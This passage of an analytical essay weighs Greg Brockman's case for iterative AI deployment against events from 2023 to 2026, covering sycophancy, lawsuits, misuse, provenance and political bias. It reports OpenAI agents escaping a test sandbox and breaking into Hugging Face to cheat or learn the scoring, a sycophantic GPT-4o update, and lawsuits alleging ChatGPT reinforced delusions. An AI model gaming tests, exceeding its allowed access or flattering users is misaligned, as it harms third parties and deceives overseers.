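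No leading lab announced a pause in response to the letter. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days with some new models, whereas GPT-4's testers had had about six months. Labs can cut testing time and still compete on safety if their automated tests are good enough to replace human testers, but an event later that month suggested that OpenAI's were not.

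### Flattery and the state lawsuits

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, encouraging their anger and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, after three days, the same period in which Brockman had not wanted to switch off ChatGPT.

OpenAI said afterwards that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the results of automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update and later called that the wrong decision. It also thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem, since people tend to like agreement.

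Brockman could point out that release exposed a fault the tests had missed, and that OpenAI corrected it within days. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the fault was a form of the persuasiveness he had wanted to address early. His argument also assumes that user feedback makes a system better. In this case, the feedback helped make the system worse, and testers had noticed something wrong before the release.

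The lawsuits allege much more serious harm. By August 2026 OpenAI was defending product-liability cases over claims that ChatGPT had reinforced delusions or suicidal thoughts, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). Florida sued the company in June, and eight more state attorneys general did so on 14 October. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

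These are allegations, and it is hard to establish what part a chatbot played in a person's death. If the states are right, though, the failures did serious harm. Sydney had shown in February 2023 that a chatbot could begin making intense emotional appeals during a long conversation. Roose, a journalist testing the product, was not won over by its romantic advances. A lonely or delusional person might have been, so his experience was weak evidence that the behaviour was harmless.

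### The Hugging Face incident

Iterative deployment treats release as the point when a system first affects the outside world. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did so before release, while taking a cybersecurity test. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents wanted data for cheating on the test. METR, an independent evaluator, later concluded that they had mainly been after information about how OpenAI scored it. Either way, the break-in harmed a company that had no part in the test, and releasing the system earlier or later would not have protected that company.

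Brockman told reporters that the incident was "indicative of just the moment that we're in". He suggested that the models were now capable in so many fields that it was hard to keep track of how good they were at any one. In 2023 he had worried that the public underestimated AI, and now he was describing the same problem inside OpenAI. He said that the company was taking the incident "very seriously", and argued that it showed why defenders needed access to models with such skills. Some observers wondered whether OpenAI had staged the attack to advertise those skills. Forlini found no evidence of this, but noted that the company's post about the attack ended by inviting security teams to apply for access.

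Stratechery pressed Brockman on why OpenAI had not used its own models to find holes in the test environment. He answered that the AI had been in a sandbox, an enclosure meant to isolate a program from everything else, and had found very creative ways out. He also said that earlier models would have found far fewer weaknesses, so starting a couple of months sooner would have achieved much less. That is plausible, but OpenAI had anticipated the problem. By Brockman's own account, some of its best engineers had started building a more secure sandbox early in the year because they expected models like these.

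OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems. By late August it had frozen some experiments and paused a major training run, ThePrint reported, and Altman was saying that safety mattered more than "any company's momentum". Brockman told Stratechery that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". This emphasis on safety is very different from the rule that a release without failures has come too late, but it fits the caveat he attached.

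On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the break-in, which OpenAI had called a "warning shot". The state alleged that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

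## Misuse, false content and political bias

Brockman's best example of something OpenAI could learn only from releases was how people would abuse its models. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, the company prepared for people to use it for misinformation, but the most common abuse was spam advertising drugs. With ChatGPT, the most common abuses were creating accounts in bulk and, again, spam.

OpenAI had published much the same account a year earlier in *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022), which listed promotions for dubious medical products among the real cases of misuse its staff had seen. But a list of the abuse a company catches tends to overstate the share of spam, because spammers work in bulk and are easy to notice, while people running propaganda campaigns try to look like ordinary users.

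### Scams, propaganda and hacking

The company's recent reports on misuse still contain a lot of petty crime. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers bought social media ads aimed at Indonesian men who liked golf, yachts and fine dining. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted the men who clicked. Human scammers then took over on Telegram, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men for larger and larger payments. They also used it to analyse their accounts and write daily reports, and at least one user gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking it for tax advice.

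OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. That ratio compares how often each use occurs and doesn't measure harm. A scammer can send one generated message to thousands of people, while checking a suspicious text message protects one person.

The misinformation OpenAI had expected from GPT-3 did appear, but most of it reached few people. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two Chinese campaigns. One blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Most of the second campaign's posts got little or no response, and OpenAI put it in the lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads. In August 2026 the company banned Russian accounts that were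 promoting a fake think tank, and judged in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that the think tank's audiences were also fairly small.

A Russian operation in Latin America did much better. OpenAI rated it Category Five, the highest level of any operation it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators ran a bogus research centre whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. ChatGPT helped produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. But the employees seem to have written much of the centre's published research themselves,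 and the operators used ChatGPT mostly for internal reports to a superior.

OpenAI found something similar when it compared posts that one propaganda operation had generated in a single batch. Some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, probably because some of the accounts posting them were much more popular. This supports Brockman's view that misinformation was not the main problem with early language models, since propagandists were never short of text.

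Banning accounts also has limits. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user later used ChatGPT to edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

Hacking fits Brockman's account least well. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were taking software designed to test an organisation's defences and running it on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. These tools search exhaustively and cost little, but they are noisy, so defenders can easily detect them for now. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses was new and that good practice would prevent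 nearly everything it had seen.

Intrusion is an old kind of crime that AI has mostly made cheaper, as it did with spam, but an intrusion can do far more damage than a spam email.

### The "last human election"

Segall asked Brockman about a prediction from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, that 2024 would be the last human election. The center's founders, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, meant that people might still run for office after that, but whoever had the most computing power would win.

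Brockman replied that people have long faked content and that the only change is how little it now costs. He thought a large number of fakes would make people value authoritative journalism more and create demand for verified identity and records of where content came from.

Brockman was right about the cost. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The man who made the recording told NBC News it took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar.

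But few fakes of this kind had much effect that year. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. They argued that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

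All three counts leave out fakes that nobody recognised. They also test the prediction only in part, because if 2024 was the last human election, the trouble would start with the next one. Experiments with conversation are more worrying for later elections. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the usual effect of campaign advertising in recent elections. Those voters had agreed to take part, though, and a campaign would first have to get opposing voters to talk to a chatbot.

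*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually direct test of Brockman's claim about journalism. The researchers worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which showed a random group of readers how hard it was to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones. Those readers came to trust the news less, including the newspaper. Yet their daily visits to its website rose by 2.5% just afterwards, and after five months slightly more of them were still subscribers. People may rely more on a good newspaper when they trust everything less. The effect was small, and the readers had already chosen a serious newspaper.

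The Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 is a harder case for Brockman, who expected readers to turn to professional editors for protection from fakes. Its operators fooled editors with seven invented journalists, using ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches. Antoniuk reported that OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen publications, most of them small or midsize, though one had almost two million Facebook followers.

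### Provenance and identity

A standard for the records Brockman wanted already existed in 2023. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a format known as C2PA. A camera or editing program adds a record of how a file was made and changed, and a digital fingerprint of its contents, then signs both with a cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature to see whether the file has been altered since.

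OpenAI began attaching these records to its DALL·E 3 images in February 2024 and joined the coalition's steering committee that May. The weakness of the records is that they can be lost. Screenshots don't include them, and many websites strip them from uploads. In October 2025 the Washington Post posted a Sora video carrying the record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description.

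By then, far more files carried provenance records than anyone was willing to display. From 1 January 2027, a California law signed that month will require large platforms to show users any provenance data a file carries. If the platforms comply, people will be able to recognise more AI content, but a missing record still won't be a sign of fakery, because most genuine pictures don't have one either. A signed record also can't show that a picture's caption is true.

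Verified identity has made less progress. Altman co-founded a company, now called World, that scans people's irises to prove that each account belongs to a different person. That could stop one spammer from posing as 10,000 people. It would not have exposed the seven Iranian journalists, because real people ran those accounts. The editors needed to know the writers' names and employers, which an iris scan doesn't reveal.

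### Artists' styles and Segall's voice

Segall also asked about artists whose styles an AI can copy, and about a model trained on her own voice and likeness. Brockman gave no rule for either. U.S. law has since drawn a fairly clear distinction, giving people much more control over their voices than over their styles.

Copyright protects particular works, not a painter's or writer's style. In July 2024 the US Copyright Office advised Congress not to extend it to style, but recommended a new federal law against unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or appearance. Tennessee had already passed a similar state law in March, largely to protect musicians. Since May 2025 a federal law has made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, but it does not cover a harmless-looking imitation of a journalist reading the news.

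OpenAI's own rule on style is stricter than the law. Since DALL·E 3 in 2023, it has told its image generators to refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. But when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, it still permitted the styles of whole studios, and users promptly filled the internet with imitations of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli. (Hayao Miyazaki, whose style most people have in mind when they think of Ghibli, was alive.)

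OpenAI's rule on voices followed a public complaint from Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the film *Her*. In May 2024 she said that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded "eerily similar" to her own and that she had turned down Altman's request to provide one. OpenAI said it had hired a different actress, but withdrew the voice. For Sora 2, in 2025, it required a living person's consent before users could put them in a video. This rule did not cover dead people, and OpenAI stopped users from making videos of Martin Luther King Jr. only after his estate complained.

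Whether companies should pay artists for training models on their work is much less settled. NAB Amplify reported that at SXSW in 2024, OpenAI's Peter Deng said artists should be part of the "ecosystem" but left it to others to work out how. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over the piracy. The settlement does not bind other companies, and the ruling on pirated books does little for artists whose pictures are lawfully on the web.

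### The dispute over political bias

Early in 2023, users found that ChatGPT would write an admiring poem about Joe Biden but refused to write one about Donald Trump. Musk called this "a serious concern" and was soon planning a rival chatbot. The poem came up at SXSW, where Brockman said people "were right to criticize us".

Refusing one of two matching requests is a fault whatever one's politics, but one pair of poems is weak evidence of a general slant, since ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Better evidence comes from *The political ideology of conversational AI*, in which Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) put 630 statements from voting-advice websites and a political questionnaire to ChatGPT and found its answers consistently left-libertarian. Röttger and colleagues (2024) objected to this kind of test in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showing that models'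 answers can change when they no longer have to pick from a fixed list. People rarely ask a chatbot to choose from such a list, so a questionnaire may not predict what it tells them.

Brockman described the mistake differently in each interview. He told The Information, before the festival, that OpenAI had been too slow to let users customise the chatbot. He told Axios that it had been too slow to respond to critics and that the system "did not reflect our goals". The Information's article doesn't support NAB Amplify's report that OpenAI regretted building in safeguards. Brockman insisted in that article that there were lines AI should never cross.

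The remedy was more consistent, and OpenAI had published it on 16 February, three weeks before the session. ChatGPT would be neutral between mainstream positions by default, and users could adjust it to their own values within broad limits. Brockman told Axios that society should set those limits in some "democratically legitimate way". In a follow-up to the session, he told Fast Company that OpenAI was working on a collective process to set them.

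The first two parts depend on the third, because somebody has to decide which positions count as mainstream before a chatbot can be neutral between them, and how far a user may move it from that neutral position. If OpenAI decides both, users have more settings but the company has as much power as before.

### Public input and measured bias

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in what it called democratic inputs to AI. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. One of the winners, the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked 500 Americans what a chatbot should care about when it answers difficult questions, such as one from a woman considering an abortion. Participants explained the values behind their answers and judged which values were wiser in that situation. About 89% felt the process represented them well. This is encouraging for such a divisive subject,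 though feeling well represented doesn't mean the process changed anything.

OpenAI set up a team in January 2024 to build on the grants. In August 2025 it published the results of a survey in which more than 1,000 people around the world ranked possible chatbot answers. Their choices mostly agreed with OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some of the document's wording but rejected other changes, including looser rules on political content tailored to particular groups. That refusal may well have been sensible, given the risk of mass persuasion, but it also showed that the public's role was advisory and OpenAI still made the decision.

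From July 2023 users could customise ChatGPT with standing instructions, and later they could choose its personality. In October 2025, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI described a test of about 500 questions, which covered 100 topics with five phrasings each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model graded the answers for faults such as giving only one side, presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own, or refusing without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. Its answers were most biased on emotionally charged questions, and strongly liberal questions produced more bias than strongly conservative ones.

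OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so the figure is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles those that are. ChatGPT was receiving 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, and 0.01% of that would still be 250,000 biased answers daily.

Outside researchers found a larger problem. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left, and both Democrats and Republicans perceived a slant. They rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted. The study predates GPT-5 and measures how people perceive the answers, not whether the answers are fair. But asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, so the default could still be improved more than two years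 after Brockman promised a neutral one.

Musk's alternative was Grok, a chatbot made by his company xAI. In July 2025 xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days it was praising Hitler on X. The same month President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. With this order an elected government began setting limits, as Brockman wanted society to do, but only on the models it bought.
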